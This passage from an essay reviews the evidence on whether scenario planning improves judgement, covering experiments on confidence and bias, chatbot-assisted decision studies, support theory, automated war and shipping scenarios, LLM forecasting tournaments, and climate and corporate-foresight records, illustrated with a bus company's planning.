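Some scenario planners have long argued that the useful part of the method is writing the scenarios. Wack warned that scenarios could run off managers "like water on a stone" if they didn't connect with what the managers already had in mind. Kees van der Heijden, another influential writer on the method, argued that scenarios take hold in an organisation only if people take part in building them.

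The bus company shows why this might be true. Suppose its finance director has always assumed that the council will cut the subsidy if passenger numbers fall. If she has to write a story in which the council raises it instead, she needs to think of a reason, and a colleague who knows the council may suggest a better one. By the end she realises that the cut was only an assumption. If she gets the finished story from a language model, she can read it in two minutes, find it interesting and still believe what she did before.

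People can use scenarios written by somebody else, as the most famous case shows. Wack's team wrote Shell's scenarios and presented them to managers, and he estimated that up to a third of the critical decision centres acted on them. Perhaps more would have done so if their managers had helped to write the scenarios. The argument for involving managers is reasonable, but the Shell case doesn't support it very well.

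The Colorado case suggests that managers can take part in other ways. The negotiators wrote the plans, chose which results they cared about, and saw where their own proposals failed. They didn't create the 8,400 futures, and would probably have gained little by inventing river flows by hand. The bus company's managers could likewise choose the drivers of change and the plans themselves, and leave the software to fill in the combinations.

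This would also help bring in local knowledge. A bus driver might know that one depot floods every few winters, or that a large employer is quietly looking for offices outside the city. A language model won't have either fact unless somebody supplies it. Managers who join only at the end can correct the scenarios they are shown but may not notice that such facts are missing.

Accountability is harder to share with software. If the company spends millions on electric buses, someone has to explain to the council why it took a particular future seriously. The Siemens team had no systematic way to trace AI-extracted statements to their source passages, so a reviewer could approve a claim without knowing where it came from. Only 27 per cent of the AI users in the World Economic Forum's survey said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for this work.

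Checking takes time as well. Some respondents to the survey complained that their work had become an audit because sources and reasoning were hidden. Suppose the bus company has eight scenarios with ten factual claims each, and each claim takes 15 minutes to check. Checking them all would take 20 hours, which could use up much of the time saved on drafting. The company couldn't check thousands of scenarios this way, so it should probably choose a few first and check only those.

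Even so, the time saved can go into discussion. *A faster way to build scenarios that yield strategic insight* (*MIT Sloan Management Review*, 2025) similarly recommends designing scenarios around the people who will use them, bringing out their unexamined assumptions, and having AI assess the scenarios and write new ones. The Borås workshop is a small example. The managers chose the ingredients for the scenarios and argued about the results on the same day, whereas in many exercises specialists take the group's ideas away and come back later with finished scenarios.

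The managers missed only the middle step, because they were listening to a presentation while the facilitator wrote the prompts. The organisers could have dropped the presentation and let the managers write the prompts. The managers would then have had to agree on what each development meant, instead of leaving ChatGPT to classify it as good or bad.

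## Experiments on whether scenarios improve judgement

The Colorado River negotiators couldn't know what they would have proposed without the simulated futures. Experiments can estimate the effect of scenarios by giving them to some people and not to others, preferably at random, and comparing their answers. Researchers usually compare how confident people are, which option they choose, or how strongly a known bias affects them, and they measure these within hours or days. None of the experiments below followed an organisation for years to find out how its decision turned out.

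There are also very few experiments. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, count 23 ways of building scenarios, few of which anyone has tested. They think one reason is management scholar Henry Mintzberg's 1977 objection that a laboratory removes the complexity that shapes an organisation's strategy. They agree that the world is complex but still consider experiments valuable. Part of their answer is that a later study doesn't have to copy the first exactly and can test the same idea in a different setting.

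### Confidence

Planners often recommend scenarios as a remedy for overconfidence. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement. All three used students, and the two that measured confidence reached opposite conclusions.

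In *Multiple scenario development* (1993), Schoemaker had MBA students forecast strategic issues they had picked themselves, such as a profit margin or a market share, and give a range around each forecast. The students gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less sure. But the study had no control group, so some might have widened their ranges anyway after a second look at the question.

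Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, tested 186 people. A control group read no scenario, while the others read one or two scenarios about how a quantity, such as world population or the murder rate in Chicago, might change. Participants then made forecasts covering the next fifty years. Reading any kind of scenario made people more confident. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one, even though a second scenario is usually added to show that things could go differently.

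These results conflict less than they seem. Schoemaker measured the width of people's ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek treated ranges and stated confidence separately. Suppose a bus company manager expects passenger numbers in 2040 to be between 10 per cent lower and 5 per cent higher than today, and rates her confidence at 6 out of 10. After reading two scenarios, she might widen the range to between 30 per cent lower and 10 per cent higher, but raise her rating to 8 because she now feels well informed. A researcher who looked only at her range would report that the scenarios had made her less confident, while one who looked only at her rating would report the opposite.

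*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* also found that a second scenario can raise confidence. People made forecasts based on one scenario, and some had also seen another describing the opposite future. Those who had seen both made more extreme forecasts, in the direction of the scenario they were judging, and were more confident in them. An optimistic scenario may seem more optimistic beside a pessimistic one. The two-by-two matrix could easily have this effect, since it pairs opposite outcomes.

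Phadnis and colleagues tested experts instead of students, at one-day workshops for American transport agencies. The participants, who included company owners, transport executives and government planners, judged real proposals for highways, railways and ports over the next 30 years. They answered the same questionnaire before seeing any scenario, after a morning spent on one scenario, and again after an afternoon session on how the investments had fared in all three or four scenarios.

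At a port, the experts' average confidence was 81.1 per cent before the workshop and 81.4 per cent at the end. At a state transport department, the spread of confidence ratings also barely changed. Although 69 per cent of the individual judgements at the port and 55 per cent of those at the department changed in some way, the changes in confidence cancelled out.

Some of these changes are probably noise. People rarely answer a long questionnaire exactly the same way twice, and the port's seven-point confidence scale left more room for small changes than the department's four-point scale. With no control group, we can't tell how many judgements would have changed without the scenarios.

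### Forecasts with a best case and a worst case

Greater confidence is a problem only if people don't also become more accurate. *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) reports an experiment that tested this with 68 business students at a Turkish university. Each student saw 20 weeks of sales for six phones and tablets, forecast the following week's demand, and decided how many of each to produce. Two of the three groups also read an optimistic and a pessimistic story about each product.

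The researchers had invented the sales figures by adding random variation to a constant average of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

| Group | Students | Average error, in units |
|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 23 | 16.9 |
| Mildly optimistic and pessimistic scenarios | 23 | 24.3 |
| Strongly optimistic and pessimistic scenarios | 22 | 23.4 |

The scenarios made the forecasts about 40 per cent less accurate, and the production decisions got worse too. Ordinary forecasting software, which did not use the scenarios, had an average error of 10.7 units.

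Goodwin and colleagues think the students paid attention to whichever story matched the latest sales figure and discounted the other, so even a balanced pair of stories can bias forecasts. If sales had just jumped to 150 by chance, the optimistic story would seem to explain the jump, and the student would expect sales to stay high.

The scenarios didn't make students allow for more variation either. Sales typically varied by 12.5 units for half the products and 25 units for the others, but the students' answers implied variation of only about 5 or 6 units in every group. Of 408 such estimates, only six were too high. Goodwin and colleagues also cite a 1987 experiment by Schnaars and Topol, in which an optimistic, a pessimistic and a middling scenario raised people's confidence in their forecasts without making the forecasts more accurate.

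This was a harsh test because the figures were random, so the stories couldn't contain anything useful about them. A story about a battery shortage, by contrast, might give the bus company real information. But the experiment shows that people can use a plausible story to explain a change that has no cause, and a language model can supply one for any change.

### Choosing a plan

Scenarios are meant to improve choices, not to forecast figures such as next week's phone sales. Experiments that test their effect on choices have had more encouraging results.

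In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) ran an experiment with 252 graduate management students. They measured framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a manager might accept a plan that "keeps 120 of our 200 drivers" but reject one that "dismisses 80 of our 200 drivers". Scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional strategy tools did. According to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their own decisions. The framing result is therefore stronger, because people may rate their decisions more highly after using a more elaborate method.

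In the transport workshops, the experts' recommendations moved in line with the scenario they had worked on. At the port, 63 per cent of the judgements that had changed by lunchtime had become more favourable when the group had voted the investment useful in its scenario, compared with 47 per cent across all investments. When the group had voted the investment wasteful, 69 per cent of the changed judgements had become less favourable, compared with 53 per cent overall.

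This shows that scenarios can change experts' minds, but it is also worrying, because the questionnaire asked what the agency should do about the real future, not the one in the scenario. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so an expert's advice at lunchtime depended partly on which scenario they happened to get. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes a related effect in studies with managers, executives and postgraduates. Showing participants a real but one-sided view of the business environment could dramatically change how they saw the future and which scenarios they developed.

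At the port, the experts who were most certain beforehand changed only 37 per cent of their judgements after one scenario, compared with 71 per cent of judgements overall. These experts may most need a remedy for overconfidence. However, someone already certain can't become more confident, which by itself would reduce the number of changes.

At a third workshop, 27 experts from a federal agency recommended how to invest in each of 13 types of infrastructure. They chose among four options, ranging from the least to the most flexible.

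| Option | Before any scenario | After all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Carry out specific projects | 65% | 50% |
| 2. More flexible than option 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 3. More flexible than option 2 | 12% | 23% |
| 4. Set aside money for this type of infrastructure | 7% | 11% |

This is the kind of change that scenario planners hope for. The bus company's plan to replace 80 buses and decide on the rest in 2032 is a flexible option of the same sort. But the questionnaire drew attention to how flexible each option was, and the experts had spent the afternoon looking for investments that worked in every scenario, so some may have given the answer the exercise seemed to encourage. The statistical test also treated the 351 answers as independent, although each expert gave 13 of them, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Staying flexible can also mean waiting, which could be the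 worse choice if the old roads are already failing, as Phadnis and colleagues suggest many experts believed.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with forecasts. Participants had to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, with several goals and a lot of uncertainty. They all used software to explore a large set of strategies, but one version presented the future as scenarios and the other as a forecast. *Scenarios Emergent!* (Lempert, 2017) adds that only 5 per cent of the strategies were robust to the worst cases, so participants were unlikely to pick a robust one by chance.

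Both groups explored the strategies in much the same way, but the scenario group chose robust ones significantly more often, mainly, it seems, because it paid more attention to the worst futures. This is good evidence that the way software presents uncertainty can change a decision even when the options are the same.

It is harder to say whether the decisions were better. The experiment counts a robust choice as a success, and Lempert helped to develop robust decision making. A person who ignores the worst case and picks the strategy with the best average result may be making the better decision if the worst case has one chance in a thousand. At one chance in five, the scenario group's caution would probably be worth a lower average result.

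*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises (2025)* reports another attempt to direct people's attention, in this case to events that nobody has listed. In a controlled experiment, a change to the usual workshop method helped to do this.

People also have to understand scenarios that come out of a simulation. In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments on the results of scenario discovery. This method usually describes the conditions in which a plan fails by setting a separate limit on each input. Software can describe those conditions more accurately, and often more simply, by combining several inputs into one measure. Participants liked the combined measures mainly when the inputs were similar in kind. The bus company's managers would probably accept a measure that combined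 the prices of electricity and diesel, but one that combined battery life with the number of people working from home might confuse them.

Parker and colleagues also interviewed experts about both kinds of scenario. The experts found the scenarios people had written easier to understand and more useful for deciding what to study. They thought those from simulations contained more relevant information and were better for weighing up options. An organisation could therefore use both, at different stages. These are the experts' opinions, and the study didn't test whether either kind led to better choices.

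### Chatbots and strategic choices

Two experiments published in 2026 tested whether a chatbot helps people think about the future. Neither gave participants finished scenarios, but both are relevant to what happens when software supplies more ideas than people would have had on their own.

Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026), in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, used a question with a known answer. They showed 348 people with some experience of making strategic business decisions videos from two startups that had sought money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The startup selling a bottle that filters water later succeeded, while the one selling a charging device for power sockets failed. Participants listed the pros and cons of each startup, then picked the one they expected to do better.

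The researchers randomly gave some people a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and gave some people only three minutes per startup, including the video.

| | No limit, no chatbot | No limit, chatbot | Time limit, no chatbot | Time limit, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 87 | 85 | 105 | 71 |
| Picked the successful startup | 62% | 66% | 54% | 65% |
| Categories covered, out of 20 | 4.1 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
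| Points per category | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Feeling of information overload | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Feeling that the list was their own | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.5 |

With unlimited time, people with the chatbot covered more than twice as many categories, such as costs, competitors and funding, but wrote less about each. They felt more overloaded and less attached to their lists, and they remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves. None of the differences in picking the right startup were statistically significant.

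The chatbot may still have made a difference to people's picks. Across the groups with and without a time limit, 65 per cent of chatbot users were right, compared with 58 per cent of the others. Allowing for chance, the true effect could be anything from about 3 percentage points worse to 18 points better. Everyone also judged the same two startups, and another pair might have given a different result. The researchers told the chatbot to use only information from the videos, which stopped it from inventing facts but also from adding useful knowledge. Kanis and colleagues registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards, and they don't present the study as a verdict against AI.

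The lists that people made with the chatbot were also further from the average list. This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that language models make people's ideas more alike. The average included everyone in the study, and the chatbot users' lists were far broader than most, so they could all have been far from the average and still have resembled one another.

Cristofaro, Augier and Leoni, in *Generative artificial intelligence for managerial foresight*, found that the amount of AI use mattered. In September 2023 they gave 252 professionals up to 90 minutes to think of new versions of a vacuum cleaner. Three of the four groups first had to imagine the company's next ten years, and two of those could use ChatGPT for that step. Three judges scored each idea for business potential, difference from competitors and feasibility.

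| Group (63 people each) | Average score, from 3 to 9 |
|---|---|
| Didn't imagine the future, no ChatGPT | 5.10 |
| Imagined the future, no ChatGPT | 6.25 |
| Imagined it with 5 to 15 ChatGPT exchanges | 7.20 |
| Imagined it with 16 or more exchanges | 5.35 |

The large gap between the first two groups suggests that thinking about the future helped even without AI. Moderate use of ChatGPT raised the score further, while heavy use removed almost all of the gain. Cristofaro and colleagues believe that moderate users thought harder, because they spent 61 minutes on the task, compared with 45 for heavy users and 34 for people without AI. But reading and answering ChatGPT takes time, so the extra minutes may not mean deeper thought.

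The limit of 15 exchanges shouldn't become a rule for planners. The researchers chose it by judging where the pattern changed on a chart of results from an 18-person pilot. Heavy users also had to complete at least 16 exchanges even if they had nothing left to ask, unlike a manager who keeps going because the answers are useful. No group used ChatGPT without the exercise about the future, so the experiment can't completely separate the effects of the two. One row of the published statistics also contains an error, pairing a test result that would normally indicate a clear difference with a p-value of 0.451, which indicates none.

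*Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking* (Wu, 2025) comes closer to real scenario planning. Thirty-two managers from three Taiwanese companies took part in four-hour workshops. Ten managers at one company used whiteboards and sticky notes, and 22 at the other two used a tool based on Google's Gemini. The AI workshops produced an average of 25.5 outside forces that could affect the company and 12.5 possible actions, compared with 14 and 7 in the ordinary workshop. Every workshop ended with three scenarios. The managers who used AI also rated their workshops higher for efficient use of time.

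The comparison of ideas uses only three workshops, one of which was run without AI. The company in that workshop might have listed fewer ideas for other reasons, such as a quieter group or a simpler business. Wu reports p-values of 0.055 and 0.088 for the two differences, close to the usual threshold of 0.05. Recalculating them from the published averages and spreads gives about 0.23 and 0.28, so gaps this large could easily arise by chance. The number of ideas is also a poor measure of their quality.

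### Probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent

More ideas can also distort people's sense of how likely things are. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a book about his long study of political forecasts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes a series of exercises in which he asked experts to imagine in detail how different futures might come about, such as Canada holding together or breaking up, and to say how likely each was. The futures were mutually exclusive and covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have added up to one, but after the experts had imagined the scenarios, the total was higher.

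The effect was stronger among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and readily doubt themselves, than among those he called hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, and their willingness to take each story seriously normally helped them. Here it led them to give too much probability to too many stories.

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, explains how this can happen. It proposes that people judge the probability of a description and not of the event itself. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when someone thinks about it. The judged probability that A is true and not B is

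support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

The important assumption is that splitting a description into parts usually increases its total support, because naming a part reminds people of evidence they had overlooked or makes it seem more important.

Suppose a manager at the bus company is estimating the chance that the plan to replace all 200 buses will lose money. In her mind, "it will lose money" has a support of 3 and "it won't lose money" has a support of 7, so she puts the chance of a loss at 3 ÷ (3 + 7), or 30 per cent. A colleague then asks her to consider the possible losses separately, by main cause.

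| Description | Support |
|---|---|
| It loses money, mainly because power is expensive | 2 |
| It loses money, mainly because batteries wear out early | 1.5 |
| It loses money, mainly because passengers disappear | 1.5 |
| It loses money, mainly for some other reason | 1 |
| Total for a loss | 6 |
| It doesn't lose money | 7 |

The chance of a loss is now 6 ÷ 13, or about 46 per cent, even though nothing about buses or batteries has changed and she may not have learned any new facts.

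The same theory explains totals above 100 per cent. Suppose the manager judges each of the company's four scenarios separately against "anything else". Each scenario has a support of 3. The other three would have a combined support of 9 if she considered them one by one, but they have only 6 when lumped together as "anything else". She therefore gives each scenario 3 ÷ (3 + 6), or 33 per cent, and the four add up to 133 per cent.

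The company could divide each figure by the total so that the figures add up to 100 per cent again. That works here because all four scenarios were treated the same way. It wouldn't help with the question about losing money, because the manager's two answers, 46 per cent for a loss and 54 per cent for no loss, already add up to 100. Only one side of that question was split into parts, but you can't tell that from the sum.

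However, making people think a neglected future is more likely can sometimes improve their judgement. Schoemaker argues that scenarios seem to work by using one set of biases against another. One such bias is the conjunction fallacy, in which people think a detailed story is more likely than a plain statement that it includes. "The council raises the subsidy because most of the remaining passengers are old" can't be more likely than "the council raises the subsidy", but it may seem so because it gives a reason. If a manager is too sure that the council will cut the subsidy, overestimating the chance of the opposite story may bring her closer to the truth.

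The effect depends on people's initial estimates. Suppose the real chance of a cut is 60 per cent, and reading some stories lowers two people's estimates by 20 percentage points. A finance director who drops from 90 per cent to 70 becomes more accurate, while a colleague who drops from 60 to 40 becomes less accurate. The foxes may have had more to lose because their judgements were better to begin with.

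Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues describe earlier experiments that fit this explanation. When people had to think of reasons for or against a belief they favoured, the reasons against it had a larger effect on their confidence. They had probably already thought of most of the reasons for it.

### From two stories to thousands

The experiments above that varied the number of scenarios used no more than four. Kuhn and Sniezek compared none, one and two, and the experts in Phadnis and colleagues' workshops went from none to one and then to three or four. The effect of thousands of scenarios on people's judgement therefore has to be inferred from these small sets.

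If the company asked people to rate the probability of each of its 3,240 stories separately, the ratings would add up to far more than 100 per cent. Even 1 per cent for each story would total 3,240 per cent. Someone who read all the stories would notice this, but if 40 managers each read 81 stories, each would see a total of only 81 per cent, which looks reasonable.

A more likely problem is that software splits one side of a question much more finely than the other. A company that wants to test a plan will ask for ways the plan could fail. If the model supplies twelve, and the manager gives each a support of 1, the manager's estimate of the chance of a loss rises to 12 ÷ 19, or 63 per cent. The longer the search for weaknesses went on, the worse the plan would look, even if every new story were less likely than the last. Managers could make this mistake even if they never took the number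 of stories for the odds, because the stories affect what comes to mind.

The figure would eventually stop rising because people can't remember thousands of stories. Kanis and colleagues' participants already felt overloaded by a chatbot's comments on two startups. After a few dozen stories, new ones would probably add little support and might make the manager forget earlier ones. The result would then depend on which stories the manager had read most recently or found most vivid. In the transport workshops, a morning with one randomly assigned scenario shifted experts' advice about the real future, so the person or program that chooses the five stories managers read has a lot of influence.

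A partial remedy is for the company to ask for ways the plan could succeed as well as ways it could lead to a loss. If the support for success then doubles from 7 to 14 while the support for a loss doubles from 3 to 6, the chance of a loss returns to 30 per cent. But the two sides may not grow in proportion, especially if the model is better at writing about disasters than about plans that go well.

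A simpler precaution is for managers to write down the odds of a few broad outcomes before they read any scenarios. They can revise these estimates later if they give a reason for each change. A new estimate is probably better than the old one if the manager has learned a relevant fact, such as that one depot floods every few winters, but the company should probably keep the old estimate if she has only read more examples of how it could lose money.

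## What later events and company results show

Given more time than an experiment takes, researchers can check whether a set of scenarios included what later happened, and whether organisations that put effort into thinking about the future do better than others.

### Wars that a planner found from 2021

Abdelwahed and colleagues ran Polyscene, their automated planner, as if the date were 1 January 2021. They asked which wars could break out among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States.

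A script used a week of news data from the end of 2020 to classify relations between the 15 pairs of countries. It classed three pairs as hostile (Iran with Israel, Ukraine and the United States), four as tense (Russia with Israel, Ukraine and the United States, and China with the United States) and the rest as neutral. Polyscene then searched for sequences of up to five events from a list of 65 types, including threats, sanctions and ceasefires. Its rules didn't allow attacks without warning, so in every war it found, one country massed forces before attacking, and a pair that wasn't already hostile also needed a threat first.

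The search found eight combinations of wars and kept one scenario for each. Together, the eight scenarios put five pairs at war.

| Pair at war in at least one scenario | What happened by 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine | War from February 2022 |
| Iran and Israel | Exchanges of strikes in April and October 2024 and June 2025 |
| Iran and the United States | Exchange of strikes in June 2025 |
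| Iran and Ukraine | No war |
| Russia and the United States | No war |

None of the other ten pairs fought. Of the 3,003 ways to choose five pairs from 15, 66 include all three pairs that fought, so someone picking at random would do this well about 2 per cent of the time.

But random picks are easy to beat. All three wars were between pairs of countries that the news data already marked as hostile or tense, and there were only seven such pairs. Listing all seven would have caught every war, with two more false alarms than Polyscene. The search improved on that list only by removing two pairs, Russia–Israel and China–United States.

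Hindsight is a bigger problem. The researchers knew which wars had happened when they published the study in 2026, and they chose the six countries, the types of event and the rules. They set the thresholds for reading the news on weeks from 2020, which guards against one kind of hindsight, but in that exercise the script wrongly classed India and China as neutral because talks dominated the week's news. Different countries might have made Polyscene look much worse.

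The result also depends on what counts as a war. In the starting data, a pair was at war only if a week of news reports showed each side using force at least 280 times. The later check counted any exchange of strikes as a war. If the few days of strikes between Iran and the United States were excluded, Polyscene would have caught both remaining wars, which random picks would match about 10 per cent of the time. Abdelwahed and colleagues present the check as an illustration, not a standalone test.

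The stories were less accurate than the list of wars. In the scenario for Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine asks for help from Iran, which the starting data had marked as hostile to Ukraine. In one scenario Iran strikes the United States first, but in June 2025 the United States struck first by bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran then fired at an American base. All three wars were under way that month, but no scenario contained all three. Using seven events instead of five increased the set from 8 combinations to 11, and one of the new combinations included both the Russia-Ukraine war and the US-Iran war.

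A higher limit on events would eventually put more pairs at war. A set with all 32,768 possible combinations would be certain to contain whatever happened, but it would be uninformative. Because a set of thousands passes this kind of test more easily than a set of five, a fair test has to compare it with a random set of the same size.

### The production stops that the shipping scenarios missed

The second case study covered how trouble on a shipping route could affect a company's stock of parts or, for one route, crude oil. The scenarios differed on three yes-or-no drivers: whether the route was closed, whether ships had diverted, and whether the company had stopped a production line. For each of four routes, Polyscene found the same three outcomes, which were a closed route, diverted ships, or both.

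| Route | What happened | How the matching scenario differed |
|---|---|---|
| Suez Canal | Attacks on ships made container lines divert from December 2023 | A blockage caused the diversion |
| Panama Canal | After a drought, one shipping line moved some cargo by rail from January 2024 | A blockage sent ships round South America |
| Baltimore | A ship hit a bridge in March 2024, which closed the port and diverted ships | It added a surge in demand that no source records |
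| Strait of Hormuz | None of the three outcomes | No match |

The Suez set also contained the week in March 2021 when the container ship Ever Given blocked the canal. The researchers didn't count this as a success because they had used the event to set their thresholds.

Getting the cause of a disruption wrong would matter to a planner because the cause affects how long the disruption lasts. Crews cleared the Ever Given from the Suez Canal in six days, while the diversion of ships caused by the Red Sea attacks was still going on two years after it started. A manufacturer that had prepared for a blockage might have kept a few extra weeks of parts and still run out.

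In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin all halted production at European plants because parts or materials were late. No Suez scenario included a production stop, although that was probably the outcome such a company most needed to hear about. In the model, a stop requires a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which already exceeds the limit of five events. Raising the limit to seven still produced no new outcomes for Suez. Limiting the number of events favours sudden disasters over shortages that build up slowly.

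### Why it is hard to test a language model on the past

Anyone can at least inspect Polyscene's rules for signs of hindsight, which is much harder to do with a language model. If the bus company asks a current model to write scenarios as if it were January 2019, some will probably include a pandemic that empties the buses, because the model was trained on text about 2020. Telling it to ignore later events doesn't remove what it learned.

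A model can appear to predict an event when it is only repeating what it read in training, a problem known as training leakage. Researchers could avoid this by testing an old model whose training text ends before the event, but old models are weaker, so the test would reveal little about current ones. The alternative is to have a current model make predictions now and wait for the outcomes.

In *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, Soru and Marshall (2025) came close to checking AI-generated scenarios against later events. Both work for Serendipity AI, which built the system they tested. In February 2024, their software identified trends in about 45,000 articles and generated 150 possible events on 15 topics. A language model estimated how likely each event was, and in October 2024 the software checked which had happened.

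The Brier score measures how accurate the estimates were. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a lower score is better. On 72 events that hadn't been used to adjust it, the system scored 0.186. GPT-4o alone scored 0.236, and answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.25.

A score of 0.25 is easy to beat. If a quarter of the events happened, someone who answered 25 per cent every time would score 0.1875, almost the same as the system. The system also used GPT-4o to estimate the probabilities, and OpenAI didn't release that model until May 2024, so the estimates must have been made after the list of events. More importantly for scenario planning, the score covers only events that the software generated, so it would be the same even if the software had missed the most important development of the year.

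### A tournament with no known answers

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) avoided leakage completely by using 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter in the autumn of 2025. Every project had started after the training cutoff of every model in the study. The researchers posted all the predictions online before anyone knew the results.

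About 20 language models read anonymous 500-word summaries of 30 projects and judged which project in each pair would raise more. Each model compared every pair twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. The researchers then ranked the projects by number of wins. They also had 346 managers make three of these comparisons each and combined the answers. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without any software.

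| Who ranked the projects | Correlation with the final ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Guessing would give a correlation of about zero and get 50 per cent of the pairs right. The models are more than a year old, and current ones may well do better.

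The lead over the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance. The lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and three investors are too few to represent the profession. Choosing the best of 20 models after seeing the results also slightly overstates its performance. But several other models scored above 0.6, and the strongest models stayed near the top in a second test on 26 projects, although their correlations were somewhat lower.

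The managers did better at picking the top projects, which matters to investors. Their five favourites raised 85 per cent as much as the true top five, compared with 50 per cent for the best investor's favourites. The managers ranked the mediocre projects badly but spotted most of the big successes.

For scenario planning, the tournament is evidence about ranking scenarios, not generating them, because the researchers supplied all 30 projects. A model that ranks well could help the bus company judge whether cheap or expensive power is more likely, but the tournament covered only a few weeks and the company is planning for 2040.

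The result eases the worry that a model used as a judge only repeats average opinion, because the managers' average opinion matched the overall order poorly and the best models matched it much better. But a company that kept only the most likely scenarios would discard the unlikely ones that could bankrupt it.

### Thirty years of emission scenarios

Expert-built scenarios have a longer record. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2021) compared four series of climate scenarios with historical data up to 2017 or 2018. The comparison covered carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry, and causes of those emissions such as economic growth and energy use.

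| Series | Actual world emissions | Actual growth of non-fossil energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Above the range after 2000 | Not compared |
| 1992 | Within the range | 1.7% a year, below the range of 2.8% to 4.9% |
| 2000 | Within the range | 1.7% a year, at the bottom of the range of 1.7% to 3.9% |
| Shared Socioeconomic Pathways | Within the range | 1.8% a year since 2005, within the range of 0.8% to 2.7% |

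Actual world emissions stayed fairly close to the middle scenarios, but part of this success came from errors that cancelled out. The 1992 and 2000 scenarios underestimated how fast emissions would grow outside the OECD countries. Emissions within the OECD were at the low end of the 1992 range and below the ranges of both later series. The scenarios were therefore useful to a climate modeller who needed only the world total, but not to a company deciding which continent to build power stations on.

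In all six scenarios of the 1992 series, non-fossil energy grew much faster than it did in reality, so the series clearly failed to cover what happened. Adding one scenario with slow growth in nuclear and renewable power might have covered it.

How accurate a scenario looks also depends on when someone checks it, because it can look wrong for ten years without being wrong over thirty. Emissions grew quickly between 1999 and 2012, and some researchers complained that the scenarios were too low. Growth then slowed, and by 2016 emissions were back near the middle of the scenario ranges.

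Experts can also benefit from a kind of leakage. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways start in 2005, but their figures appeared only in the 2010s, so the modellers knew what had happened in many of the years compared. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that knowledge of actual emissions may explain why the bottom of the range rose from one series to the next. The older series are a fairer test, but the scenarios within them differ mostly in later years. According to the IPCC, emissions in the 1992 scenarios range from 4.6 to 35.8 billion tonnes of carbon a year by 2100. Two members of the Pedersen team also helped to build some of the scenarios, but the team still reported the regional errors.

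### Do companies that practise foresight earn more?

A scenario set that includes what later happened still has no effect if nobody acts on it, so the second kind of check uses company results. *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018) provides the best-known evidence. It covers corporate foresight, a broader practice that includes watching for trends, building scenarios and trying out new products.

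In late 2008 researchers invited 467 large European companies to fill in a questionnaire, and 83 gave usable answers. The questions covered how developed each company's foresight was and how complex and changeable its market was, which indicated how much foresight it needed. The researchers scored both from 1 to 4 and grouped the companies by the gap between the scores. Seven years later they looked up profits for 70 of the companies and changes in stock market value for 42. Rohrbeck (2018) gives the averages for all the groups in a presentation.

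| Group in 2008 | Profitability in 2015 | Growth in market value, 2008 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilant (foresight matches the need) | 16% | 75% |
| Neurotic (more foresight than needed) | 10% | −6% |
| Vulnerable (one level too little) | 10% | 38% |
| In danger (two or more levels too little) | 9% | −1% |
| All companies | 12% | 25% |

Rohrbeck and Kum call this strong evidence that foresight improves performance. That seems too confident, because the groups are small and the researchers treated any difference of more than 15 per cent as significant instead of using ordinary significance tests. If about 15 of the 42 listed companies were vigilant, one company whose value grew by 750 per cent would add 50 percentage points to the group's average, the whole gap between vigilant companies and the full sample.

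The categories also make the gap harder to interpret. A company in a calm, simple market that does almost no foresight counts as vigilant because it doesn't need any, so part of the gap may come from calm markets being more profitable. Companies with more foresight than they needed did as badly as companies with too little, which means the results don't support simply doing more of it.

**Reverse causation** would mean that success leads to foresight, since a rich company can afford a department that studies the future. Rohrbeck and Kum have decent evidence against this. In 2008, the most profitable companies in each industry were on average less well prepared than the least profitable ones.

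But this answer weakens another of their findings, that 40 per cent of vigilant companies moved up within their industry by 2015, compared with 9 per cent of the others. Companies that start near the bottom have more room to rise, and some recover from a bad year whatever they do. These effects could explain some of the movement, though they can't easily explain why the vigilant companies ended up ahead.

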